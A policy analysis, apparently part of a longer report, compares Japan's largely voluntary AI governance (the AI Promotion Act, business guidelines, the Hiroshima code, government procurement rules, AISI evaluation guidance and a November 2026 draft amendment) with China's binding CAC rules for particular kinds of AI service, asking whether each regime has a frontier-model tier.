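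Public opinion seemed to favour regulation. In a survey that the group cited, only 13 percent of respondents in Japan thought they could use AI safely under current rules, and 77 percent thought AI needed regulation. But the group also worried that Japan's low use of AI would undermine its competitiveness. Only 9.1 percent of individuals there used generative AI, compared with 46.3 percent in the United States and 56.3 percent in China.

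The group favoured existing laws, arguing that AI causes different problems in different fields and that ministries already have tools for many of them. Japan has safety laws for medical devices and electrical appliances, for example, and its privacy law applies to personal data that people enter into a chatbot. In June 2023 the privacy regulator used that law to warn businesses and public bodies about generative AI. The group also wanted technologically neutral rules, which don't force or favour the use of a particular technology.

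Penalties make a rule easier to enforce, but the group argued against new ones partly because legislators need time to define what the rule covers, and the result is hard to change. Officials can revise guidelines quickly, and the group thought guidelines did less harm to innovation. It acknowledged that guidelines may depend on companies' willingness to follow them.

The group added that Japanese companies take compliance seriously, so new government rules might make them hesitate unnecessarily to launch new services. It presented this as a general impression and gave no data. The argument is also weaker for foreign companies, which the group noted provide many of the generative AI services used in Japan.

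The group preferred voluntary measures and recommended legal restrictions only where "voluntary efforts by business operators cannot be expected". It also thought the government should consider regulating AI that poses, or is highly likely to pose, a serious threat to life, property, public safety or national security. These exceptions are important for frontier developers.

### What the study group thought about the most advanced models

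The group distinguished specialised AI, such as speech recognition, from general-purpose AI, but it didn't recommend separate duties for general-purpose models. It noted that other countries had based rules on training compute or the number of users. It thought the government needed to consider which factors to use, because some high-performing models no longer depended on scale. This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but it doesn't justify having no tier for general-purpose models.

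The group also used "systemic risk" differently from the EU, to mean a malfunction that spreads from one system to others. It imagined many AI systems working together to support society and then behaving in unexpected ways, which could happen even if none of them was a frontier model. It wanted each ministry to deal with such risks under its existing laws, and the government to consider new laws if those proved inadequate.

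The group left it to the ministries responsible for security to address AI that could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. It therefore postponed a decision on some of the main dangers that California's SB 53 addresses.

### What "risk-based" means in the December 2025 guidelines

Article 13 of the Act requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted the resulting *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. It lists ten things to consider, such as safety, fairness, privacy and innovation. It also sets out four basic policies, the first of which is a "risk-based approach".

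Under this approach, organisations identify and evaluate the risks of their AI and take measures that fit its potential impact, considering the field and purpose of its use. The guidelines set no risk levels, and they expressly avoid a single definition or standard of appropriateness. Under the guidelines, organisations should respond according to their size, position and risks, and the technology and knowledge available.

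Each organisation grades its own risks. Two hospitals could judge the same drug-dosing chatbot differently, and there would be no official scale for deciding which was right. Organisations have to consider risks that no legislator has listed, but a careless company can rate its own risks as low, and outsiders have little basis for challenging the rating.

The guidelines are more specific about what businesses should do. They should:

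- set up a process for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with the involvement of management
- explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users about the system's limitations
- take measures against criminal misuse, harmful outputs and malfunctions
- plan how to keep services running in an emergency
- communicate with the holders of the data they use, such as copyright owners

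A footnote recommends combining internal tests with independent external ones, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company asked to disclose its training data should respond as fully as it can. If the data is a trade secret, the company should at least consider and discuss the request sincerely.

Research institutes should follow these recommendations when they provide AI to third parties. A model that an institute uses only for its own experiments is therefore largely outside this part of the guidelines, even if it is very capable.

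One passage in the guidelines resembles a tier, but it doesn't meet the test for a general-purpose or frontier tier because it doesn't refer to generality, capability or compute. It asks businesses that develop and provide AI "with significant social impact" to try to create ways of sharing the benefits with copyright owners and other data holders. The guidelines don't define significant social impact, and a narrow system could have it too, such as one that decides who gets a loan. The request is also unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

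The non-binding guidelines refer companies to other texts, including the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to Clifford Chance, the guidelines don't mention publicly naming companies that behave badly, which the media had reported as a possibility when the government proposed the Act. The firm sees an indirect legal benefit in following the guidelines, which could help a company's directors show that they had met their duties if something went wrong.

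### Frontier models and agents in the Basic Plan

The Act also requires a national AI plan, which the cabinet first adopted on 23 December 2025. The government replaced it on 14 July 2026 with the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). One reason for the early revision was the progress of frontier models. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* cites a Jiji Press report that officials prepared the June draft with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, because of the growing risk of cyberattacks.

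The new plan repeatedly refers to "highly capable frontier AI" but doesn't define the term. Because attackers could use these models to find unknown weaknesses in software, the government intends to inspect its own important systems with them before attackers do. It also plans to warn software vendors and operators of critical infrastructure, and to work with foreign governments and AI developers.

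The plan focuses even more on AI agents, which pursue a goal by repeatedly planning, acting, checking the results and revising their approach. It raises concerns about chains of malfunctions that cause large-scale failures, attacks that agents carry out on their own, and uncertainty over who is responsible when an agent causes harm. The government will write rules for public bodies that introduce agents and continue to examine how to divide liability. At an expert panel's meeting in June, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka argued that unclear responsibility was discouraging Japanese companies from using agents, according to the official minutes.

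Much of the technical work falls to Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in February 2024. Under the plan, AISI will hire more technical staff, assess models' cybersecurity abilities, collect information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and help write guidelines for agents. It will also evaluate frontier models to help prevent events that threaten national security. Ministries are supposed to use its findings to improve their rules and guidelines.

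This could add substantially to what the government knows, but the plan doesn't require developers to give AISI access to their models or to wait for its results before release. It assigns each measure, including the new tasks, to named ministries. In December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had gone further in an urgent proposal on AISI. It wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them, though this would still have been voluntary.

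The plan therefore doesn't create a frontier tier. It singles out a group of models by capability, at least loosely, but gives the duties to the government. It also commits the government to continuously reviewing its rules, including the Act, in response to risks from frontier AI.

### Support for domestic models

Japan also wants to build more advanced AI of its own, a goal separate from regulating it. The Cabinet Office plan includes support for data centres, chips, Japanese-language data and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. It also includes support for open models and for "multimodal" foundation models, which handle several kinds of input such as text and images, for use in robots and other machines. The government wants to avoid depending too much on any one country or company. At the June meeting, the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, put expected public and private investment in AI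 and semiconductors at more than ¥100 trillion by the 2040 financial year.

These measures offer developers money, computing power and data. They don't create a tier, because a company doesn't take on safety duties merely by having a powerful model that qualifies for support. Some of the support comes with binding rules. A 2026 amendment to Japan's privacy law lets organisations share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, and introduces penalties for breaking the conditions. But those conditions cover how organisations handle data, and apply regardless of the resulting model's size.

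Japan's strategy may have made it easier to do without frontier regulation. It focuses on robots and AI for particular industries, where the country has useful data and manufacturing experience. Many of the general-purpose models people in Japan use come from abroad, so strict rules for frontier developers would fall mainly on foreign companies. This reduces the burden on domestic industry, but Japan also has less influence over those foreign companies.

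### The reported "high-impact" category

In April 2026 the trade site Tech Jack Solutions reported that Japan was already preparing a frontier tier under the Act. *From Guidelines to Governance* said that an expert team was responsible for defining "high-impact" frontier models, probably by the third quarter of the year, and that the Act's most demanding provisions would have no clear scope until the team defined them. Two days earlier, another article on the site, *Japan AI Regulation Is Now Statutory*, had described reports of such a category as not independently confirmed.

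The official documents don't support the claim. The Act has no demanding provisions that depend on a future definition. The expert panel's terms of reference cover the guidelines, the government's research and the Basic Plan, and don't mention high-impact models. An April 2026 Cabinet Office paper lists the themes of the panel's working groups, such as investment, data and AISI, and high-impact models aren't among them. The minutes of the panel's April and June meetings don't mention them either. The trade site may have confused ideas about a future reform with existing powers.

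At the June meeting, however, the panel's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, announced a new working group to discuss the rules on AI, citing the growing risks from AI and cyberattacks. By November the government was discussing amending the Act to add duties for the most capable models.

### Whether advice can restrain a frontier developer

Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University and a member of the expert panel, pointed out at the panel's April meeting that information gathering under Article 16 of the 2025 Act is voluntary. He argued that as AI becomes part of society's infrastructure, the government needs to make its guidance and advice more effective and should keep improving the Act as binding law.

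This is a serious problem for frontier models because officials need good information to give good advice. If a developer's private tests suggest that a new model can help people attack power grids, the developer can keep the results to itself, and officials may not know what to ask for. Even if officials learn of the danger and advise a delay, the Act imposes no penalty for ignoring the advice, and the developer may lose customers to a rival by following it.

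The government's original answer, given in the study group's report, was that a law without penalties can still influence companies by stating their responsibilities, that existing laws already punish many of the harms AI can cause, and that guidelines can keep up with technology that changes every few months. Some in industry agree. Miho Naganuma of the technology company NEC told the panel in April that businesses were already improving their own practices. She thought a system that encouraged this could be effective while limiting the burden on them.

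This reply is fairly convincing for a hospital or a carmaker, which already has a regulator and a law to obey. It is much less convincing for a company that trains a frontier model, because industry-specific laws mostly apply once somebody uses the model in that industry. The study group's own standard is that legislation is appropriate where voluntary efforts aren't enough, and competition between frontier developers is a good reason to expect that they won't be.

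The government now seems to accept part of the criticism. In June, Onoda promised to review the Act actively and continuously, and by autumn officials were drafting penalties.

### The draft amendment of November 2026

On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of binding duties for advanced AI, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). Companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures. The government could require reports from them, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties.

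A week later the group produced an outline focused on high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Providers, including foreign companies, would have to take safety measures and report to the government. 日本時事新聞 reports that penalties would apply only to companies that failed to comply with reporting requirements or government orders, so a company wouldn't be punished just for releasing a dangerous model.

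According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November that would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proposal includes on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. It would apply to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

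If parliament passed a law along these lines, Japan would have a frontier tier, because the law would define a class of AI by capability and impose duties on its providers. The class appears to depend on performance and potential for misuse, which fits the study group's earlier doubts about training compute. Somebody would also have to decide which tests to use and what score puts a model in the class.

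The reported maximum fine is similar to California's $1 million per violation and far below what the EU can impose on a large company. For a leading developer, inspections and the threat of prosecution might matter more than the fine. As of early December 2026, the proposal is still a draft, and the government's powers under the Act are limited to investigation, advice and the undefined "other necessary measures".

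## Japan's business guidelines and its rules for particular uses

Unless parliament adopts the November proposal, the Japanese government will continue to rely mainly on voluntary guidelines to tell AI companies what it wants from them. The main guidelines for business are *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from Japan's internal affairs ministry and its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The two ministries published the first edition in April 2024, merging three older sets of guidelines, and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. They call the guidelines soft law without legally binding force, and intend to keep revising them. The guidelines cover anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, including public bodies, but not people who use AI privately.

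The ministries chose this form for much the same reasons that the AI Promotion Act has no fines. The guidelines set goals and leave the methods mostly to companies. A long appendix offers examples and checklists for companies that want more help.

### Developers, providers and business users

The guidelines sort businesses by role. Developers build AI models and systems, and their work includes collecting data, training a model and adjusting it after release. Providers build AI into products or services that they offer to others. Business users use AI in their own work. For example, a company that trains a language model is a developer, a company that turns the model into software for screening job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with that software is a business user.

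Under version 1.2, a business that fine-tunes a model and also offers the resulting system is both a developer and a provider, according to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm. In the EU, most fine-tuning doesn't make a company a model provider. Version 1.2 defines training as setting or improving a model's parameters, so putting examples into a prompt doesn't count.

The guidelines make separate recommendations for each role. Developers should check their training data for bias, keep records of how they built the system and tell providers about foreseeable risks. Providers should keep to the uses that the developer considered safe, and monitor the system's outputs. Business users should follow the provider's instructions and be careful about entering personal data. If they use AI to help evaluate someone, they should tell that person, have a human make the judgement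 and explain it on request. The supermarket chain should therefore tell applicants about the screening software, although the guidelines don't give a rejected applicant any right to sue.

These roles don't amount to a general-purpose or frontier tier, because the same basic recommendations apply to all developers, whatever they build.

### The common principles

The same ten principles apply to all three groups. The ministries expect businesses to put seven of them into practice themselves: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They expect businesses to work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education, fair competition and innovation.

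Some of the detail under these headings is fairly demanding. Businesses shouldn't develop, provide or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. This rule is close to one of the EU's prohibitions but carries no fine. Businesses should also ensure that humans can control an AI system as necessary, taking account of the severity and likelihood of possible harm, and keep logs for investigating accidents. Other parts give businesses a lot of discretion. For example, transparency doesn't necessarily mean disclosing algorithms or source code, and businesses may take trade secrets into account.

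The principles can also conflict. The ministries acknowledge that a developer who concentrates on accuracy may compromise privacy or fairness, and that too much concern for privacy may reduce transparency. They don't rank the principles, but say developers should weigh their business risks against the effects on society and decide for themselves.

### How a company assesses its own risks

The ministries want companies to match their precautions to the risk. They also worry that excessive precautions could discourage the use of AI or reduce its benefits.

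They recommend a cycle that they call agile governance:

1. Analyse the benefits and risks of the AI system over its whole life, along with public attitudes and other outside conditions.
2. Decide whether to go ahead and, if so, set goals for managing the risks.
3. Design a management system to meet those goals, and operate it.
4. Check whether the system works, and improve it.
5. Repeat the analysis as technology, laws and public expectations change.

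According to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, version 1.2 adds material to make this more practical. Companies should assess each of their uses of AI, rate the risks at levels such as high, medium and low, and plan their response in stages. A bank might rate a tool that summarises meetings as low risk and one that recommends which loan applicants to refuse as high risk, then spend most of its testing budget on the second. The appendix refers companies that need help to a report by an industry association and to Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses.

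The appendix also separates technical risks, which come mainly from AI systems themselves, from societal risks, which already existed and which AI may amplify. Version 1.2 moved discriminatory output from the technical group to the societal one, on the grounds that whether an output is discriminatory is partly a legal and ethical question. The move doesn't imply that discrimination is a more or less serious risk, because the table doesn't grade risks by severity.

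This method probably works well for a company that wants to be careful but doesn't know where to start. However, each company grades itself, which is also a weakness of the government's December 2025 guidelines. The ministries' main warning to careless companies is that they may lose business if society considers their efforts inadequate.

### Agents and physical AI

Version 1.2 mainly adds material on AI agents and "physical AI". The ministries define an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. They explain that "autonomously" includes lower degrees of autonomy, so fairly simple systems can count as agents. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out what to do and acts on the real world, as a delivery robot or a self-driving car does.

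The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter lists the risks that the ministries associate with these systems. The systems may take actions that nobody intended, give attackers more ways in, generate malicious code or become too complex to control easily. Companies should build human judgement into the process, give each system only the permissions it needs and remember that data may remain in a robot's hardware. For example, a travel agent's AI system could search for flights and draft a booking, but would have to ask an employee before paying.

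This is sensible advice, and it singles out a class of AI for extra care. However, the class consists of systems that act on their own. It includes a warehouse robot that can only move boxes, but might exclude the most capable model in the world if its developer offered it only as a question-answering chatbot. The agent provisions therefore do not meet the first part of the test for a general-purpose or frontier tier.

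### The extra provisions for advanced AI systems

The guidelines also include provisions from the Hiroshima Process for developers of the most capable systems. The G7 began this process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and had agreed on principles and a code of conduct by the end of that year. The ministries reprint both and use the Process's definition of advanced AI systems as "the most advanced AI systems", including "cutting-edge foundation models" and generative AI systems.

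All businesses should follow the principles where these are relevant to them. The code is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and the ministries encourage those developers to refer to it. It has eleven actions:

- identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment, using both internal and independent external tests
- look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
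- publish reports on each significant new release, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety evaluations
- share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society
- adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management
- protect models, including their parameters, against outside attackers and disloyal employees
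- help people identify AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible
- give priority to research on safety and social risks
- give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease
- help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them
- manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property

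The first action is the most specific. Developers should test at several points, particularly before release, and keep records of what they did. They should consider whether a system could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit weaknesses in software, or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also watch for models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, threats to democracy, and a single event setting off a chain reaction that affects a whole city.

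Much of this resembles the later rules in Europe and California. The EU's Code of Practice also covers the weapons and cyber risks, as well as loss of control over a model, which self-replication could cause. The main difference is that developers who ignore Japan's list face no consequences.

### Whether this is a frontier tier

The ministries' definition of advanced AI systems meets the first part of the test because it defines a class by capability. The definition is loose, though. The more natural reading includes generative AI systems only when they are among the most advanced, but a broader reading could include an ordinary image generator.

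It is less clear whether the guidelines attach duties to that class. "Encouraged to refer to" is a very weak instruction, and someone could fairly object that inviting a developer to read a document doesn't impose a duty. But the code that the ministries reprint lists many things that developers "should" do, and the test covers instructions whether or not they are enforceable. These actions also go well beyond what the guidelines recommend to other developers.

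Japan therefore does have a frontier tier, though a voluntary one with no numerical threshold.

The missing threshold does little harm while the tier is voluntary, because a developer who is unsure whether the tier applies can follow the code anyway without much legal risk. It would matter much more if the November proposal became law, because a company facing an inspection or a fine would want to know which of its models were covered, and no authority decides that under the guidelines.

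### The OECD reporting scheme

In December 2024 the G7 members also agreed on a framework for developers to report what they are doing to follow the code. It has operated since February 2025 in cooperation with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Developers check their own practices against the code and submit their answers to a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes on its website. The Japanese ministries expect developers of advanced systems who follow the code to take part.

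By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted responses, nine of them Japanese companies. These nine include the telecoms groups NTT, KDDI and SoftBank, the technology companies Fujitsu and NEC, and the AI developer Preferred Networks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also submitted responses.

Many of these organisations don't develop frontier models. NTT, for example, promotes its tsuzumi language models as lightweight and cheap to run. Organisations can report on a model without proving that it is advanced, so the list of participants is a better indication of which companies want to be seen as responsible than of which have the most capable models.

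Participants told the scheme's organisers that reporting had improved coordination between their teams, clarified who was responsible for what and helped them compare their practices with international standards. These benefits are plausible, but the companies that reported them had chosen to take part, and the benefits don't show that any model became safer. Publication gives researchers and rivals something to check, and a false answer could damage a company's reputation, but a developer with something to hide can choose not to report.

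### Rules for medicine, driving, finance and hiring

Japan's binding rules for risky uses of AI are mostly in laws that predate the current technology, and individual ministries add their own guidance. Each field classifies AI differently. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy, included a list of the ministries' guidance in a January 2026 briefing for its advisers.

**Medicine.** Medical software has the clearest risk grades. Under the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, devices fall into four classes according to how much harm a malfunction could do. Software that would fall in the lowest class, because its failure would pose almost no danger to life or health, doesn't count as a medical device. Class II products usually need a certificate from a registered private body, and most products in Classes III and IV need the health minister's approval after an expert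 review. Officials decide whether a program is a device by considering how much its results contribute to diagnosis or treatment and how likely it is to cause harm if it goes wrong.

A tool that suggests drug doses could therefore need approval before sale, while a program that tells hospital visitors how to find a ward wouldn't. The size and generality of the underlying model don't matter. A general chatbot whose developer doesn't intend it for medical use stays outside the system, even if patients regularly ask it about their symptoms. The law also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of future changes, which suits AI products that improve after release.

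**Driving.** Road law uses the international levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Since April 2020, Japan has allowed Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. The vehicle must meet the transport ministry's safety standards. Since April 2023, Japan has also allowed Level 4 services, which need no driver within a defined area or set of conditions. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must have someone supervise the service, often remotely.

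These levels measure how much of the driving the machine does and don't directly measure danger. The first Level 4 service, in the town of Eiheiji, used small carts that travelled at up to 12 kilometres an hour along a former railway line. An ordinary car with advanced driver assistance is only Level 2 but can do far more damage on a motorway. The legal duties rise with the level because the human does less of the driving and so can be held less responsible. That is a good reason to classify vehicles this way, but it is a different reason from the severity of the harm they could cause.

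**Finance.** The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks and insurers, has relied mainly on existing financial law and on discussion. Its *AI Discussion Paper* of March 2025 invited financial companies to discuss the obstacles to using AI and warned about the risk of being too cautious to try it. It doesn't list high-risk financial uses. The agency's 2021 principles on model risk are closer to a grading system. In them, the agency asks the largest banking groups to keep an inventory of their models and rate each one's risk themselves, so that the riskiest receive the most scrutiny. The principles apply to simple statistical models as well as AI.

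**Hiring.** No Japanese law deals specifically with AI in recruitment, which the EU treats as a high-risk use, but general laws restrict it. Employers may not discriminate by sex when recruiting, and generally may not set age limits. The Employment Security Act limits the personal information that they and recruitment agencies may collect about applicants, and the privacy law restricts what they may do with it.

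Japanese authorities applied these laws in 2019 to Recruit Career, which ran a popular job site for students. The company had used browsing data to predict how likely individual students were to turn down job offers, and sold the scores to employers. The privacy regulator issued formal recommendations to the company, and the labour ministry gave it administrative guidance. The company had already closed the scoring service. Existing law was adequate to deal with this misuse of data, but it would be less useful against a screening tool that used only lawfully collected data and was bad at judging people, because no regulator checks such tools before employers use them.

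### The government's test for its own projects

Japan has an official test for high-risk AI, but it applies only to the government's own use of generative AI. The test is in *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), a Digital Agency document first adopted in May 2025. The second version took effect on 1 September 2026, with some parts applying earlier. Unlike the guidelines for business, this guideline belongs to a set of rules that national ministries must follow when they buy and run information systems.

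The detailed rules cover generative AI that takes in text or speech and produces text, images or speech. Agents and video generators fall under the reporting and supervision arrangements but don't yet have detailed rules. The guideline doesn't apply to systems that handle state secrets or other sensitive information about national security and public order. Local governments may use it as a reference.

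Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who decides whether a project is likely to be high-risk. An assessment sheet helps with this by asking three questions:

- **What is the task?** The sheet looks for work in which an error in the AI's output could have serious consequences. This includes work that affects people's basic rights, safety or property, work that could seriously affect a company's business, sensitive areas of policy, and tasks that need a professional qualification or a high degree of explainability.
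- **Who will use the system?** Users may be the general public, a defined group of outsiders who know enough to judge the output, or government staff.
- **Does somebody check the output?** The sheet distinguishes systems whose output a person assesses before use from those whose output takes effect directly.

If an error could have serious consequences, the sheet rates the project as probably high-risk, regardless of the other answers. Services open to the general public seem to get the same rating. For other projects, the rating depends on whether someone checks the output.

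The Digital Agency gives three examples. An AI system whose mistake could affect an official procedure and force a company to stop operating may be high-risk. A tool that writes and sends email replies is high-risk if no official reads the replies first, even if only one ministry uses it. A search tool that helps registered members of the public find government services suited to their needs and sends them to the official page is low-risk.

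The search example treats people who have registered on a website as a defined group able to judge the output, although registering doesn't make anyone an expert. A ministry could perhaps lower a project's rating by adding a login page. The agency partly guards against this by telling chief AI officers to consider all the circumstances, such as whether users can easily check the sources, rather than apply the sheet mechanically.

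The first version of the test had a fourth question, about whether the system would store or learn from confidential or personal data. In a January 2026 paper on the revision, Digital Agency officials proposed dropping it. They argued that the government's security rules already required access controls, so the risk of leaks was not much greater than in other systems. They also proposed making the test stricter about unchecked output. Under the old test, a ministry could get a low risk rating for an unimportant internal task even if nobody checked the results. The officials no longer thought it was safe to assume such uses were low-risk now that the test might apply to agents, whose effects they couldn't yet predict.

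### What follows from a high-risk finding

A ministry that considers a project likely to be high-risk must report it to the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board, which is made up of outside experts and officials. The report describes the project's purpose, the measures to reduce its risks and the plans for maintaining quality once it is running. The board evaluates the project and gives advice. The reporting duty also applies if a project becomes risky later, for instance because a ministry opens an internal tool to the public.

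The chief AI officer makes the final decision on a project's risk level. The board can't veto a project, but it can demand information about those the ministry has rated low. A high rating may also lead to extra requirements in the contract with the supplier. Auditors should consider whether the ministry has put its promised safeguards in place. The agency wants ministries to go ahead with valuable high-risk projects as long as they manage the risks properly.

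A related rule covers staff who build their own agents. If a system lets them create agents that carry out tasks without anyone checking the output, the ministry must either restrict this or require staff to report such agents before using them. This seems wise, since an employee could otherwise quickly create a high-risk system without starting a recognizable project.

Ministries have a separate procedure for services such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Before using such a service for work, even a free one, they must consider the risks and seek advice from the National Cybersecurity Office. One concern is that a foreign government could censor or seize data held on servers in its territory. The procedure sorts services partly by where they run, which the three questions on the assessment sheet do not cover.

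The Digital Agency reported that all 25 ministries and agencies were using generative AI by the end of December 2025, 18 of them throughout the organisation. It said none had reported a "risk case", meaning a serious problem specific to generative AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the ministries report their own cases, and most of the period came before they started using more autonomous systems.

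The guideline creates a high-risk tier, because ministries have duties for these projects that they don't have for others. It isn't a tier for general-purpose or frontier models. A project that uses the world's most capable model to search a ministry's own files could be rated low risk, while one that uses a much weaker model to draft decisions on welfare benefits could be rated high risk. Among Japan's official texts on AI, the guideline comes closest to the EU's approach to high-risk uses, although the EU's duties will also apply to private companies and will require a formal assessment before sale.

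### The AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) helps to run the advisory board, and it has also published advice on how to test AI systems. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, first issued in 2024 and updated to version 1.10 in March 2025, is mainly for people who manage the development or provision of systems built on large language models. It names ten things to evaluate:

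- control of toxic output, such as information that would help terrorists
- prevention of false or manipulative output
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk uses, and uses that the developer didn't intend
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness, meaning stable performance when inputs are unusual
- quality of data
- verifiability, meaning whether someone can later check how the system was built and used

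For each of these, the guide describes the desired state of the system and suggests questions or tests. An evaluator might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or ask it the same question in several forms to check that the answers are consistent. AISI recommends repeating the evaluation at suitable times, since the system and the ways of attacking it change. A companion guide explains how to do red teaming.

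The AISI guide's list suits ordinary products better than frontier models. It covers information about weapons under toxic output, but has no separate heading for loss of control or for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The older Hiroshima code is more specific about these dangers. A developer that followed only the AISI guide could produce a chatbot that is polite, accurate and protects privacy without finding out whether the underlying model could copy itself to another computer.

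AISI sets no pass mark, and no result triggers a legal duty. Even a developer that gets a very poor result doesn't have to report it, delay the release or fix the problem. The guide also doesn't define a class of powerful models.

The guide can still become binding through a contract. The Digital Agency used it, along with the guidelines for business, to write a checklist for ministries buying generative AI. The checklist covers matters such as false output, security, personal data and what the supplier must do after an incident. Officials put the requirements that fit the project into the tender, and the winning company has to meet them. A tool for searching internal documents, for example, may not need controls on harmful output. A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the checklist, however powerful its models are.

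## China's binding rules for particular kinds of AI service

China relies much less on advice than Japan does. Since 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often with other ministries, has written separate binding rules for each kind of AI product it wanted to control. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client alert, explains that the newest rules supplement the older ones, so a company with one popular app may have to follow several sets.

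| Product | In force since | What the rules cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Algorithms that select, rank or push online content, or that schedule work such as deliveries | Explain how the algorithm basically works; let users turn off personalisation |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Tools that generate or alter text, images, voices, video or virtual scenes | Label synthetic content; verify users' identities |
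| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; prevent and remove illegal content; handle complaints |
| Content labelling | 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content online | Add visible labels and hidden marks |
| Human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | AI companions and similar services | Prevent addiction; protect children and the elderly; assess safety |

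The rules classify AI by what a product does for its users. None mentions training compute or bases duties on a model's capabilities.

The CAC wrote the recommendation rules for businesses such as short-video apps, online shops and food-delivery platforms. A shop, for example, may not use what it knows about a loyal customer to charge them more. These rules also set up an online filing system for algorithms, which the later rules reuse.

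The deep synthesis rules cover face-swapping, voice cloning and similar tools. Providers must tell users who want to edit someone else's face or voice to get that person's consent. A company that supplies the technology to other businesses may have to file it too, so these rules reach a little further up the supply chain than the others.

Under the labelling measures, providers must add a visible label, such as a caption at the start of a video, and embed hidden information in the file that marks it as AI-made. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden information. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format. Enforcement seems to be growing. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that regulators had become stricter, partly because of the labelling requirements.

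### AI companions

The 2026 rules on human-like interaction apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They expressly exclude customer-service bots, work assistants, educational tools and programs that only answer factual questions.

Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and need a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact or to make users dependent on it. If a user shows signs of addiction, the provider must remind them that they are talking to a machine, and display another reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be planning suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

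Providers must also assess the service's safety and send a report to the CAC's provincial office. According to Latham & Watkins, this duty applies before launch, after a major technical change, when the service may threaten national security or the public interest, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Before listing a companion app, app stores must check that its assessment and any necessary filing are complete.

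The user thresholds are the closest thing in these rules to the numbers that define tiers in Europe and California, but they measure how many people use a service rather than how capable its model is. A companion service with two million users exceeds them even if its model is weak, and the rules don't cover a frontier model that its developer offers only as a work assistant.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms people's lives or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is probably the bigger threat.

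### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The Interim Measures of 2023 matter most for powerful models. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English copy of the full text, defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. This definition covers both GPT-5 and a simple program that draws cartoon cats, so the measures do not meet the first part of the test for a general-purpose or frontier tier.

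Much of the text is about content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent output that incites subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred. They must also take steps against discrimination and respect copyright and privacy. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

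The measures also provide for managing generative AI services by category and grade, but they don't define any grades. A draft standard with five risk levels may eventually supply them.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore give its staff an AI assistant, and a laboratory can use an unreleased model to write code, without following the measures. Other laws, such as those on data and personal information, still apply.

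### Filing, step by step

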